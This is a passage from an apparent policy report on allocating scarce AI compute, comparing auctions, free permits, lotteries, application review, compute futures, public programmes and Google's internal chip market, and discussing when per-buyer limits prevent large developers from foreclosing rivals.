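Every lab is better off, and the public loses more than half its revenue. Someone who wants several independent labs might still prefer the second column, but that outcome depends on A's strategy. A per-buyer limit would spread the compute whatever A did.

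Demand reduction is risky for A if it misjudges its rivals. If D wanted 20 units instead of 10, A's request for 30 would leave half of D's bid unfilled, so the price would be 5 and A would gain only 150. Rivals' demand is easier to guess when a few large companies know each other's businesses well, as the leading AI developers do.

A higher reserve price can remove the temptation. With any reserve between 5.5 and 7, A gains most by asking for all 60 units. But if the regulator sets the reserve at 9, only A will buy, and 40 units will go unused.

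Charging each winner its own bid doesn't solve the problem. The start-up Computable chose this rule for an auction of H100 time that closed in July (*Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need*, 2026). In the four-lab example, A would then try to bid just over 7 instead of 10, and a lab that guessed wrong could lose units to another that valued them less.

A Vickrey auction does give bidders a reason to bid honestly. Each winner pays the value that everyone else loses because of its purchase. If A had not bid, C and D would have received units worth 190 to them, and the regulator would have kept the other 30, which it values at 3 each. A therefore pays 280 for its 60 units and gains 320, and it would not gain more by asking for less. By the same reasoning, B pays 220 for its 40. The larger buyer pays 4.67 per unit and the smaller one 5.50, which would be hard to defend in a scheme meant to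 prevent concentrated power.

### Giving permits to existing users

Free allocation favours companies that are already large. Suppose A used 40 units last year, B used 40 and C used 20, while D had not yet started. If the regulator gives out permits based on last year's use, D gets nothing. If the labs can trade, A will buy C's 20 units for between 7 and 8 each, and each lab will end up with the same compute as under the auction. But the auction raised 700 for the public, while free allocation raises nothing and C makes at least 140 by selling its permits.

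Governments may accept this because companies resist a cap less when they don't have to pay for permits. Bornstein and Bedi proposed free allowances for a similar reason, to stop companies moving abroad. But if permits were worth $2 per GPU-hour, free permits for the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would be worth about $31 billion a year. At the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's use, the permits would be worth $16 billion more than at the bottom. A regulator would therefore need audited records, and every company would have good reason to dispute them.

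The regulator must also choose which year's use to count. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, so permits based on a year-old record would have covered only about a quarter of its use. Updating the record every year has the same drawback as Bornstein and Bedi's rolling averages, because using more compute now earns more free permits later. A company might therefore use a permit for nearly worthless work rather than sell it for 7.

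### Drawing lots

A lottery requires little information and gives newcomers the same chance as established companies. If the regulator draws the four labs in random order and fills each request until the units run out, the compute will be worth about 867 to its users on average, compared with 920 in the auction. That loss is small, but the estimate assumes that labs request honestly and can use part of what they asked for. If A needs all 60 of its units for a single training run, it has a 42% chance of getting too few.

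The United States tried lotteries for mobile-phone licences in the 1980s. McMillan (1994) reports in *Selling Spectrum Rights* that the telecoms regulator received some 400,000 applications, many of them from speculators. A group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. A ban on resale would keep speculators out of a compute lottery, but would also leave compute with winners who turned out not to need it.

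### Judging applications

Expert reviewers can consider factors that bids don't reflect, such as whether a project will produce public knowledge. They might give lab D its 10 units because it works on vaccines, even though it made the lowest bid. Reviewers need to understand every project to do this well, but most of their information comes from applicants, who have an incentive to exaggerate. Review also takes time, during which the chips lose value. Reviewers often trust applicants with a good record, so a new lab may do no better under review than under free allocation.

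| Method | Who tends to win | What the regulator needs to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Companies with the most money and the most profitable uses | Who may bid, and a sensible reserve price | Large buyers hold back bids; users with little money get nothing |
| Free allocation | Companies that were large in the year that counts | Audited records of past use | Newcomers get nothing; companies waste compute to protect their share |
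| Lottery | Anyone eligible | Who is eligible | Speculators enter; large projects get too little |
| Review | Applicants with strong records and well-written proposals | The merits and real needs of each project | Exaggeration, delay and lobbying |

### Why compute is hard to auction

In the four-lab example, all units are identical and each is useful by itself, which isn't always true of real compute. A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, usually in one place and for weeks, so half the chips may be worth much less than half the price of the full set. Dagens PS's *Datorkraft*, a Swedish article based on reporting by The Economist, notes that the same chip can vary widely in performance and price between cloud companies.

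Suppose a lab would pay 900 for a cluster in June and July together but nothing for either month alone. Another company would pay 400 for June, and a third would pay 450 for July. If the regulator sells June first, the lab has to bid more than 400 to win it without knowing what July will cost. If an unexpected bidder then pushes the price of July to 600, the lab must either pay 1,000 in total for something worth 900 or keep a month it can't use. Auction theorists call this the exposure problem. A lab worried about such a loss will bid too little or stay out of the auction.

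A combinatorial auction solves this by letting bidders bid on packages. The lab bids 900 for June and July together and wins both months, because the other two companies' bids for the separate months come to a combined 850. If it had lost, it would have paid nothing.

Package bids also help when chips are partial substitutes. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, describes a buyer who prefers Nvidia's B200s but would accept more of the older H100s, for more hours, at a slightly lower price. Such a buyer might offer $100,000 for a week on 100 B200s or $84,000 for a week on 250 H100s, on condition that it wins only one. A computer then searches for the combination of bids with the highest total value. Buyers who don't mind interruptions can bid for scattered hours and fill the gaps around large training runs.

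The search can become enormous because a buyer could choose more than four quadrillion different sets of weeks from the 52 in a year. Accepting only unbroken stretches reduces the number to 1,378, but a buyer that could pause its work can then no longer offer that flexibility.

Package bidding can also work against small buyers. Suppose June is worth 500 to one small company and July is worth 550 to another. Together they should beat the lab's 900 for both months, but each hopes the other will raise its bid. If they stop at 400 and 450, the lab wins even though its use is worth 150 less than theirs combined.

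Gensyn's *From Bundles to Time* argues that combinatorial auctions are too slow and that auctions tend to exclude smaller participants. Gensyn, which builds decentralised compute markets, would instead sell slices of time in a few tiers of capacity. Time slices work for jobs that can stop on one machine and resume on another. They suit a university's small experiments better than a frontier training run, which needs thousands of connected chips at once. A government could take package bids for large clusters and sell the remaining hours in a simpler market.

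### Building a market for compute

Google already uses an internal market to divide AI chips among its teams. A market between companies is harder to build because they have to agree on what they are trading and whose prices to trust.

In July 2025, the White House made such a market an official aim in its AI Action Plan. According to the plan, as reported by MeriTalk, anyone who needed large-scale compute often had to sign a long contract with a big cloud company, which most academics and many start-ups couldn't afford. The plan recommended spot and forward markets like those for other commodities. In a forward market, buyers and sellers agree on a price now for delivery later. Federal science and standards bodies were to work on this with industry. The plan did not call for a cap or a government-run auction.

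The same month, Auctionomics and OneChronos announced that they would build a market based on combinatorial auctions. Auctionomics is an auction-design firm co-founded by Paul Milgrom, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics and is known for his work on spectrum auctions. OneChronos already runs combinatorial auctions for American shares. The new market would let companies agree on prices for future capacity, and eventually bid for compute, power and energy storage as one package.

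The designers spent much of their time deciding exactly what to sell, according to Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*. Buyers tend to think in tokens and sellers in clusters of chips. Milgrom said they had found a standard building block but would not describe it in detail, and OneChronos declined to name any companies that had signed up. In September 2025, Salmon wrote that both firms were hinting that they would launch soon. Chmiel (2026) reported in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* that OneChronos was still seeking approval for the marketplace in August 2026. Milgrom's methods have a long record in spectrum auctions but did not yet have one in this compute market.

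Smaller companies moved faster. Compute Exchange told Upstarts Media that it had held a GPU auction earlier in 2025. In Computable's auction, buyers stated how many machines they wanted, for which weeks and at what price. In August 2026 Fluence opened auctions for reserved clusters with more than 6,000 GPUs in 13 countries, according to its announcement in Fortune (2026). That is less than 3% of the number in SpaceX's Colossus 1 alone, so these auctions can't show how the largest developers would behave. Nvidia's marketplace doesn't use auctions. Cloud companies accept or reject each request and then settle the terms with the customer, according to Nvidia's *Reserve large-scale GPU capacity for AI workloads*.

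Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, launched a market for spare cloud capacity in 2014 and closed it in 2016. Its head later said it had come too early, according to Dagens PS. Demand is far greater now, but one company's compute is still hard to compare with another's.

### Betting on the price of compute

Futures contracts are simpler to organise than auctions because nobody has to deliver chips. The American exchange CME Group (2026) announced contracts based on the hourly rents of the H100 and B200, measured by the data company Silicon Data. Each represents a month's rent, or 730 GPU-hours, and settles in cash.

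Suppose a lab buys 100 B200 contracts at $8 an hour. If the index averages $9 over the month, the lab receives $73,000, which makes up for the higher rent it probably has to pay. If the index averages $7, the lab pays $73,000. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* explains that cloud companies such as CoreWeave could use futures to protect themselves against falling rents, and large buyers such as Meta could do the same against rising ones.

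CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026, but it needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), published in August, raised concerns that companies mostly agree on compute prices in private, that large suppliers may be able to manipulate those prices, and that an hour of compute may not yet be standard enough to trade like other commodities. Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026) reported that the commission received more than 100 responses. The review of CME's contracts now runs to 8 January 2027.

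Europe was quicker, with futures on rents for four Nvidia chips starting to trade on an EU-regulated venue on 3 December, according to the company announcement *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026). Their prices come from an index of what a year of reserved capacity costs in the United States.

Compute is an awkward basis for futures. A trader who expects oil to be expensive next year can buy some now and store it, which keeps today's price and the futures price connected. Nobody can store a GPU-hour, and each new generation of chips changes the value of the old ones, as Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026) points out. The price of a compute future therefore depends mainly on what traders expect rents to be.

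The indexes are another weakness. In early December, Ornn's and SemiAnalysis's hourly B200 prices differed by $2.30, or about $1,700 on a single 730-hour contract. If a lab rents a different chip in a different region, its futures contract could barely track its costs. Two investors told Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* that they had turned down compute-trading start-ups, partly because they worried that the shortage might not last.

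Futures also don't determine who gets the chips. A lab with a perfect hedge still has to find a supplier, and it may end up paying for reserved machines it no longer needs. Jasper Zhang, who runs the compute company Hyperbolic, has proposed a resale market for that situation, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). Futures could give a regulator a public price to help it set a reserve price or estimate the value of a free permit, but the indexes would have to agree much better than they do now.

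### When the highest bidder is not the best user

An auction gives compute to whoever will pay the most for it. Mohammad Akbarpour, Piotr Dworczak and Scott Duke Kominers studied when that is a mistake in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (2024). In their model, a public body has a limited supply of goods and cares more about some recipients than others, for example because they are poor. It can't see directly who those recipients are, but it can see labels, such as where someone lives, and learn from what people are willing to pay.

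They find that the case for cheap or free goods is strongest when low willingness to pay is a good sign that someone has little money, and the public body can't help that person more by spending the revenue from a sale. Market prices work better when willingness to pay mostly reflects how useful the good is to each person. A designer can also combine the two by selling the best goods at high prices and rationing the others at low ones.

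Suppose a company would pay $8 for a unit of compute and a university would pay $2. The government values each dollar of benefit to the university at five times a dollar of benefit to the company or a dollar of ordinary revenue. Selling the unit to the company produces a total value of 8, divided between the company and the government. Giving it to the university produces 2 × 5 = 10, so the gift is better.

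But the government does better still if it can sell the unit to the company for 7 and give the money to the university. The company gains 1, and the university's 7 counts as 35. The university can then buy compute or hire researchers, whichever it needs more. Free compute makes more sense when the government can't easily tell which laboratories deserve support, because compute that recipients can't resell appeals mainly to people who will use it, whereas a cash grant appeals to everyone.

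The model includes only benefits to the people who receive the goods, which leaves out a large part of the problem with AI. Bids don't reflect the help a university's published results can give thousands of others, or the danger a company's careless training run can pose to people outside the auction. A company's bid may even include the value of keeping compute away from a rival. A subsidy for useful research, or a charge like Christoph's risk multiplier, would address the benefits and harms to outsiders more directly than giving poorer bidders extra weight.

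### Public programmes that review applications

Several governments already give researchers and small companies access to compute without capping the rest of the market. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) distinguishes programmes that build general supercomputers from those that build AI machines, support networks of smaller data centres or help users pay for commercial clouds. Most of these programmes mainly serve researchers.

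The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation. Researchers submit proposals, and those selected get time on government supercomputers or on machines and services that companies contribute. Under the AI Action Plan, the government would use NAIRR to give more researchers access to private companies' compute. A company's contribution doesn't cost the government much, but the company can stop contributing when capacity runs short and researchers need it most.

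EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, reviews larger requests more thoroughly. When it opened its AI machines to companies in 2025, a fast procedure offered beginners up to 5,000 GPU-hours and more experienced users up to 50,000, while larger projects went through a fuller assessment. Fifty thousand GPU-hours would run about 68 chips for a month. The largest known training run, at about 350 million GPU-hours, would need about 7,000 grants of that size.

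India has relied more on price. Under its IndiaAI Mission, the government approves users and subsidises their time on chips that private companies supply. By late 2025, the mission offered more than 38,000 GPUs at about 65 rupees an hour, or less than a dollar. Running continuously, they could provide about 333 million GPU-hours a year. The whole public pool would therefore take about a year to match one frontier training run, probably longer because some of its chips are less powerful than an H100.

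A total cap could allow public programmes on a much larger scale. If a government group reserved 1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025, public researchers would get 160,000 of them, several times India's pool. At $4 a GPU-hour, the forgone revenue would be about $5.6 billion a year.

Low prices produce long queues. Even at $2 an hour, a free grant of 50,000 GPU-hours is worth $100,000, so many people will apply even if they have only a moderately good use for it. Suppose a programme receives four times as many requests as it can fill. Giving everyone a quarter of what they asked for would ruin the larger projects. If it accepts one applicant in four and each application takes 40 hours to write, applicants will spend 160 hours of work for every grant awarded.

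A programme can reduce this waste by charging a small price, as India does, or by giving out small amounts almost automatically, as EuroHPC does. A lottery among projects that pass a basic check would also spare reviewers from ranking proposals of nearly equal quality. Large grants still justify careful review, which South Korea repeats in rounds for the teams it supports.

Davies and Vipra warn that public money can strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. Vouchers for commercial clouds carry this risk most directly. In a shortage, vouchers worth $1 billion would mostly raise prices and move chips from one customer to another, and much of the money would go to the cloud companies. Reserved permits avoid that because they give researchers a share of the supply. But someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and large AI companies also employ scientists and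 publish papers. Davies and Vipra recommend attaching conditions to access and protecting public compute strategies from industry lobbying. Requiring recipients to publish their results would at least make a reserved permit less useful to a company that wanted it for a commercial product.

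## How Google's internal market allocates AI chips

While exchanges and start-ups try to build compute markets between companies, Google already runs a large one internally. It allocates several hundred thousand AI chips among Google's teams, which use company-issued credits rather than money.

The idea of a market for computer time dates from 1968, when Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on Harvard's PDP-1, a computer that only one person could use at a time. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) calls it a manual futures market because users bid for blocks of time in advance. The price moved with demand, and the organisers could give more important projects better access. Researchers have built similar markets every few years since, but *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, 2005) said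 that the idea had not caught on. Amin Vahdat, who co-wrote that paper, later helped to describe Google's system.

The internal market that Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quota Marketplace* covers a double-digit percentage of Google's AI chips and has several thousand users a day. These chips are for training models, because most training jobs can stop and resume later, while a service for customers usually can't. For other chips, Google still uses an older method, in which each business unit has a fixed pool that planners divide among teams every three or six months. A team that needs more in the meantime has to persuade an administrator to find chips for it.

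### From a budget to a chip

Google's central administrators give each business unit a market weight, which fixes its total purchasing power. The unit's administrators give each team a steady income of credits. A unit can issue as many credits as it likes, but issuing more doesn't increase its purchasing power. If its weight is W and it issues C credits an hour, each credit is worth W/C in a common currency. For example, a unit with a weight of 600 has credits worth 2 each if it issues 300 an hour, or 1 each if it issues 600.

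Engineers submit their jobs to a queue that their team can reorder. An automated bidder works down the queue, estimates what each job will cost and uses the team's balance and income to set a bid for each type of chip. Engineers can set a maximum price for a job, so a low-priority experiment can wait until chips are cheap. A dashboard shows current prices and prices from the past several months. Most teams keep the default settings unless prices become very volatile.

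About once a minute, the market looks for the lowest price at which the teams' combined demand fits the supply. Each team then receives x chips:

x = min(d, b/p)

Here d is the number of chips the team needs, b is the number of credits it bids and p is the price per chip. The team gets as many chips as it needs or as many as its bid can buy, whichever is fewer.

Suppose three teams want one type of chip, and all bids and prices are per hour:

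| Team | Chips needed | Credits bid | Chips received if supply is 100 (price 4) | Chips received if supply is 60 (price 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 200 | 50 | 25 |
| B | 50 | 120 | 30 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 160 | 20 | 20 |

With 100 chips available, the price settles at 4. A can afford 50 chips and B can afford 30. C could afford 40 but needs only 20, so the three teams take exactly 100.

The system charges teams every five minutes for the chips their jobs occupied. If C uses its 20 chips for an hour, it pays 80 credits and keeps the other 80 it offered. A team has no reason to hold on to idle chips, as it might if it feared losing them at the next quarterly review.

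Some business units also own chips bought earlier, and their teams get a discount. If a unit owns s chips and takes z more from the shared supply at a price of p, its teams pay pz/(s + z) for each chip. A unit that owns 30 chips and takes 60 more at a price of 3 credits charges its teams 2 credits per chip, which covers the 180 credits it owes the shared market. Sivan and colleagues keep this feature for historical reasons, but it still gives an advantage to units with large earlier holdings.

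### Limits on sudden bids

A team that has saved credits for months could spend them all at once and push everyone else's jobs off the chips. One safeguard caps each team's bid at its income multiplied by a number called its income leverage. If a team earns 100 credits an hour and its leverage is 3, it can't bid more than 300 credits an hour, however much it has saved.

The other safeguard requires a team to be able to sustain its bid for 120 minutes. If A receives no income during that time, it needs at least 400 credits to bid 200 an hour. Without this rule, a team could win chips for a few minutes, interrupt other teams' jobs and then run out of credits. The rule also keeps bids from jumping whenever the system adds income or deducts charges.

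### Changing the supply without changing the budgets

Google often needs to remove chips from the market at short notice, for example when customer traffic surges. With fixed pools, someone has to decide which teams lose chips, whereas administrators of the market don't have to change any budgets. If Google takes 40 of the 100 chips in the example, the price doubles to 8. A and B each lose half their chips, while C keeps all 20 because it had bid more than it needed to. If Google raises the supply to 130, the price falls to zero and every team gets what it needs.

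Credits make this possible because they aren't tied to a particular chip or place. A team has to renegotiate a right to 1,000 H100s in one data centre when the data centre closes or the chips go out of date, but it can spend credits on whatever is available. Administrators can so decide how much purchasing power a team deserves without deciding which chips it should use.

Sivan and colleagues also argue that credits, unlike chips, are not zero-sum, because an administrator can give one team more without taking any from another. But the chips are still limited. Suppose a unit issues 300 credits an hour and one team gets 100 of them, a third of the unit's purchasing power. If administrators give another team 300 more while the unit's market weight stays the same, the first team's share drops to a sixth. Administrators can decide more quickly because they no longer have to choose which teams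 lose chips, but giving one team more credits still reduces the number of chips the others can buy.

### Fuller use of the chips

The main evidence comes from comparing the market with a conventional pool of the same popular chip. Each had hundreds of thousands of chips. Jobs occupied an average of 93% of the chips in the market and 75% of those in the conventional pool.

Google's engineers distinguish prioritised jobs, which run on chips allocated according to company priorities, from opportunistic jobs, which use whatever chips are free. Opportunistic jobs occupied 5.67% of the chips in the market and 33.5% of those in the conventional pool. Subtracting these from total use leaves about 87% of chips in prioritised use in the market and 41.5% in the conventional pool.

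These differences are large, but Google did not assign teams or jobs to the two pools at random. Jobs that can stop and restart suit the market better and also make it easier to keep chips busy, so some of the difference may come from the mix of jobs. In the market, a job has priority if its team has enough credits, so the figures for prioritised use show that chips went to teams with purchasing power. This indicates useful work only to the extent that Google set its budgets well. Occupancy is also an imperfect measure of useful work, because a busy chip may be running a badly designed experiment.

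A second comparison is more convincing because Google added a new type of chip to a market pool and a conventional pool at the same time. Teams in the market pool began using it almost as fast as it arrived, while use in the conventional pool lagged well behind. Nobody had announced the new chips widely, but engineers saw the low price or heard about it from colleagues. In another case, a new chip was cheap at first because teams had to adapt their software to it, but its price soon rose almost to that of an older chip that could do similar work.

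The market also uses chips that would otherwise sit partly idle. Google keeps spare chips for surges in traffic, and it often receives new chips days or weeks before they are due to go to a business unit. Because it can take these chips back within minutes, it can lend them to the market in the meantime. Over one ten-week period, they always added at least about 25% to the market's capacity.

### Interrupted jobs and chips in the wrong place

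This flexibility makes teams' allocations less certain. They change with the price, so the market interrupts jobs somewhat more often than fixed pools do. An interrupted job loses little if it saves its progress regularly, but otherwise it may have to start again.

Google's designers chose one worldwide market for each chip type over a separate market at each location, because many of the local markets would have been small, with volatile prices. As a result, a team can win 64 chips when the free ones are not where its job has to run. In about 10% of cases, jobs compete for chips at a location even though their teams have won enough in the worldwide market.

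A job may also need its chips wired together in a particular shape, such as 64 chips in a 4×4×4 cube, which takes 16 connected machines. The market allocates chips by number, without a check on whether the free ones form a cube, which causes conflicts in about 1% of cases. Package bids could handle such needs directly, but Google's designers chose a single price per chip because it was simpler to run and easier for engineers to understand.

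Chips can also stand idle while the system decides who gets them, and this delay reduced occupancy across the fleet by about 1.3%. Google has since recovered part of the loss by moving more of the scheduling into the market and shortening the process to about 30 seconds. A fault could now do more damage, because more depends on one central system. If the market stops working, Google falls back on the last valid set of allocations.

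### Why prices can do better than turn-taking

A simpler credit system could let teams take turns without prices. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which every user has a fair share of a resource. Users earn credits when others borrow the part of their share they don't need, and also receive some for contributing to a common pool. They spend one credit for each unit they borrow. When there isn't enough for everyone, the users with the most credits go first, and these are usually the ones who have received the least of the resource so far.

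In one of their examples, three users share six units over five rounds, and each needs an average of two units per round. If the system divides the units as evenly as it can each round, without adjusting for past allocations, one user gets 10 units and another only 5, because their needs peak at different times. Karma gives each of them 8. It also discourages exaggeration, since a user can't increase its useful total by asking for more than it needs.

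But a Karma credit always buys the same amount, so users can't show that a chip matters more to them today than tomorrow. Suppose two teams share two chips for two days. A chip is worth 10 to the first team on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, and the reverse to the second. If both ask for two chips every day, Karma gives each team one chip a day, worth 11 to it over the two days. In a market, each team spends all its credits on the day it values chips most and gets both chips that day, worth 20 to it.

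Sivan and colleagues prove that the market's outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning no other division of the chips could help one team without hurting another. Their proof supposes that such a division exists. At the market's prices, the team that gains must receive chips that cost more than the ones it bought, or it would have bought them instead. By the same reasoning, every other team's chips must cost at least as much as before. The new division would then cost more in total, which is impossible because the market already allocates every chip in every round at those prices.

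The proof assumes that no team is big enough to affect the price and that teams always want at least as many chips as there are. It also assumes that each team correctly predicts its own needs and future prices, and spends its credits in the best possible way. The model has only one kind of chip, in fixed supply, and no chips that belong to particular units. Google's real market is much more complicated, with many chip types and locations.

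Under the fairness theorem, a team that pays at most f times the average price over the whole period gets a share of the chips that is at least 1/f times its share of the credits. For example, a team with 10% of the credits that pays 25% more than average will get at least 8% of the chips. Sivan and colleagues observed that the average price a team paid varied less in the long run than prices did from moment to moment, so f should often be close to 1. But fairness here only means that chips are allocated in proportion to credits, so if Google gives a team 1% of the credits, 1% of the chips counts as fair.

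They also prove that turn-taking systems such as Karma can't guarantee more than 1/n of a fair share when n teams compete. Suppose ten teams share ten chips for ten days, and one team needs all ten chips on the first day and none afterwards. Karma would give it one chip, because Karma has no information about future demand. In the market, that team gets all ten by spending its whole budget on the first day while the others save theirs. The others will save only if they expect chips to be cheaper later. Karma's guarantees don't need this foresight, so the comparison somewhat favours the market.

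### Could rival companies use the same system?

The budgets would be the hardest part to copy. Google's managers can decide how much purchasing power Search or YouTube should have, and everyone works for the same company. A government that ran such a market for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to set their market weights, which would largely determine who got the chips. If it based the weights on past use, it would favour already large companies, as free allocation does. If it sold them, it would be running an auction for money. Google's system partly works this way, because business units pay real dollars for their market weights and could spend that money on staff or equipment instead.

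In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* reported that Google's researchers had to wait for chips. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity that its own researchers are* attributed the shortage to capacity Google had sold to Anthropic and Meta. Before a merger in 2023, researchers at the Google Brain lab each had credits for buying chips at fluctuating prices. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), some pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. A limit on each person's credits would have done little to stop a determined group from running a large job.

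Credits also create different incentives from money. In the four-lab auction described earlier, the largest buyer gained by asking for less, because the price fell and it kept the money it saved. A Google team can use the credits it saves only to buy more chips. Suppose team A in the example bids 100 instead of 200 in one hour, then adds the other 100 to its usual bid in the next. It gets about 36 chips in the first hour but pushes the price up in the second and gets only 57. Its total is about 94 chips, compared with 100 if it had bid normally both times. Credits that companies could sell for cash would bring back the incentive to hold down bids.

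A public data centre for researchers could adopt much of Google's system, because its operator could set the budgets. But researchers from different institutions don't share a boss. *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) describes Mirage, an earlier experiment with such users, which used credits to auction time on 148 wireless sensors at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. Eighteen research projects registered in the first six months. To discourage hoarding, the system took 5% of any credits saved above a set level every four hours and shared them out.

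Users still found ways to exploit the rules. Mirage accepted the bids with the highest price per sensor-hour first, and most users wanted all 97 sensors of the main type. One user bid 1,590 credits for all 97 for 32 hours, but a rival outbid them by offering 130 credits for 40 sensors for four hours. Nobody who needed all 97 could then use the rest, so the rival got the other 57 for 6 credits. At busy times, bids for more than two hours also failed, because short bookings kept filling the gaps before a longer one could open. AuYoung and colleagues had already hidden the bids and changed the booking window when the trick with the 40 sensors appeared. In a compute market, long training runs would be the most exposed to such tactics.

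The same group's other market, Bellagio, failed for a different reason. It sold extra processing time on a worldwide research network, but everyone on the network already got a basic share free. It attracted only 23 bids in 2005, and the group closed it within months. Companies would also ignore a credit market if they could easily get chips elsewhere.

The assumption that no buyer affects the price would also fail for rival AI developers, because a handful of them use so much of the world's compute. A developer can win customers when its competitors run short of chips, so it would have a motive to keep chips from them. Google's teams mostly lack that motive.

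Sivan and colleagues describe how a dishonest bidder could exploit that motive by submitting a job that probably can't start and is set to fail at once if it does. The bid raises the price for everyone else, but the bidder pays nothing because the system charges only for chips in use. If a fourth team in the earlier example bid 80 credits for 100 chips in this way, the price would rise from 4 to 5. A would get 40 chips instead of 50 for the same 200 credits, B would get 24 instead of 30, and the market would set aside 16 chips for a job that never runs.

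Google relies partly on company policy, which forbids teams from deliberately disrupting one another. A market used by rival companies could charge bidders for everything they win, but some would then pay for chips in the wrong place. It could instead use Vickrey prices, though these are harder to understand and differ from job to job. Neither method would stop a company from paying full price for chips to keep them from a competitor, a practice economists call foreclosure.

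## Why an auction can concentrate compute, and what a per-buyer limit changes

An auction works well when each bid reflects how useful the compute is to the bidder. When bidders are business rivals, a bid can also reflect the benefit of leaving a rival without chips. A large AI developer may then outbid a smaller one that would have made better use of the chips. This risk is the main economic argument for limiting how much one buyer can get.

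### Paying to keep a rival out

Suppose one company has a market for AI services to itself and earns 100. A block of compute comes up for auction. If a second company won it, that company could enter the market, and each would then earn 40. The newcomer will bid up to 40 for the block. The established company will bid up to 60, because losing would cut its profit from 100 to 40. The established company therefore wins at a price of about 40, even if it has no use for the chips.

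The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. The established company outbids the newcomer whenever one company alone would earn more than two competitors combined, as in this example, where the totals are 100 and 80. Competition usually reduces the combined profit because it lowers prices. Customers would gain from the lower prices, but they don't bid in the auction.

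*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) lists several conditions that this result depends on. The highest bidder must be nearly certain to get the patent, the newcomer must have no other way into the market, and the established company must have no competitors yet. The old technology must also keep some value. If the new technology would make the old one worthless, the newcomer could also earn 100 and would bid just as much as the established company.

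Today's compute market doesn't fit these conditions well. A developer that loses one auction can rent chips elsewhere, wait for new ones or write more efficient software, and a company trying to buy up the supply would have to keep buying as factories shipped more. A cap on total compute removes many of these obstacles, because nobody can add chips beyond it. Blocking a rival then costs less and lasts longer, so a government that caps compute has more reason to worry about foreclosure than one that doesn't.

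Companies in other industries have bought scarce inputs to keep them off the market. *Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2007) cites British petrol companies that bought filling stations and poured concrete into the underground tanks. It also cites the investment bank Salomon Brothers, which bid for up to 94% of the US Treasury bonds in an auction so that it could control their resale.

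Letting companies trade permits doesn't solve the problem. Stephen Salant pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) that a newcomer could win the patent and then sell it to the established company. In the example, the two companies earn 20 more together if only one of them operates, so they have a reason to make such a deal whoever wins the auction, and customers face a single seller either way.

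### When several large companies bid

Several established companies may find it harder than a single one would to keep a newcomer out, because each would prefer that another pay to do it. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005) study this situation in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*. Suppose two established companies would each lose 50 if a newcomer won a block of compute, and the newcomer will bid up to 40. Either company would gain by paying 40 to stop it, but would gain more if the other paid. If each waits for the other, the newcomer sometimes wins. One of them may even do best to stay away from the auction, because the other must then outbid the newcomer or lose 50.

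Selling two blocks instead of one can make it easier for established companies to keep newcomers out. Each established company can buy one block for 40 and avoid a loss of 50, so they share the cost without needing an agreement. In *License Auctions and Market Structure*, Jehiel and Moldovanu likewise find that selling more licences need not increase competition when there are more established companies than new licences. A regulator that divides compute into more lots to help newcomers may therefore not help them.

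The same labs can also bid differently depending on whom they expect to win. Suppose labs X, Y and Z would each get 10 of direct benefit from a cluster. X and Y sell similar products, so each would lose 30 if the other won, but only 10 if Z did. Z would lose 20 if either of them won. Each lab will pay up to its direct benefit plus the loss it avoids by winning. If X and Y see each other as the main rival, each bids up to 40, and one of them wins at that price. If both see Z as the main rival, they bid no more than 20, and Z, which would pay up to 30, wins for 20. The winner and the price differ even though each lab's benefit and potential losses are the same in both cases.

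### When compute is plentiful enough to hoard

Eső and colleagues model identical companies that first compete for a fixed amount of production capacity and then sell the same product. Each additional unit costs more to produce. When capacity is very scarce, all the companies end up the same size. When it is more plentiful, one company buys a large amount and leaves some of it unused, while the others buy little and use all they buy. This happens however many companies there are.

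A small example with two AI companies shows why. Each unit of service takes one unit of compute, the price per unit of service is 12 minus the total number of units sold, and a company that sells q units has other costs of q²/2. In this model, the auction leads to the split of compute that gives the companies the highest combined profit.

With 5 units of compute, the two companies get 2.5 each and use everything. With 6 units, an equal split would give customers 6 units of service at a price of 6, for a combined profit of 27. But if one company holds 4 units of compute and the other holds 2, the larger one earns most by using only 3.33. Customers then get 5.33 units of service at a price of 6.67, and the combined profit rises to 28. The split changes from equal to unequal at 5.6 units, so raising the supply of compute from 5.6 to 6 reduces service from 5.6 to 5.33. Limiting each company to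 half the compute would restore the equal split and raise service to 6.

In this model, a limit does nothing when compute is scarcest, because the companies would divide it equally anyway. The limit starts to matter when the shortage eases or the total cap is loose. The idle capacity in the model may not occur in AI, since a developer with more chips than its customers need can use them for research. But its rivals would still be short of compute, and customers would still have less choice. The model also assumes that large companies have no advantage in production, which is doubtful for AI because a frontier training run needs so many chips at once.

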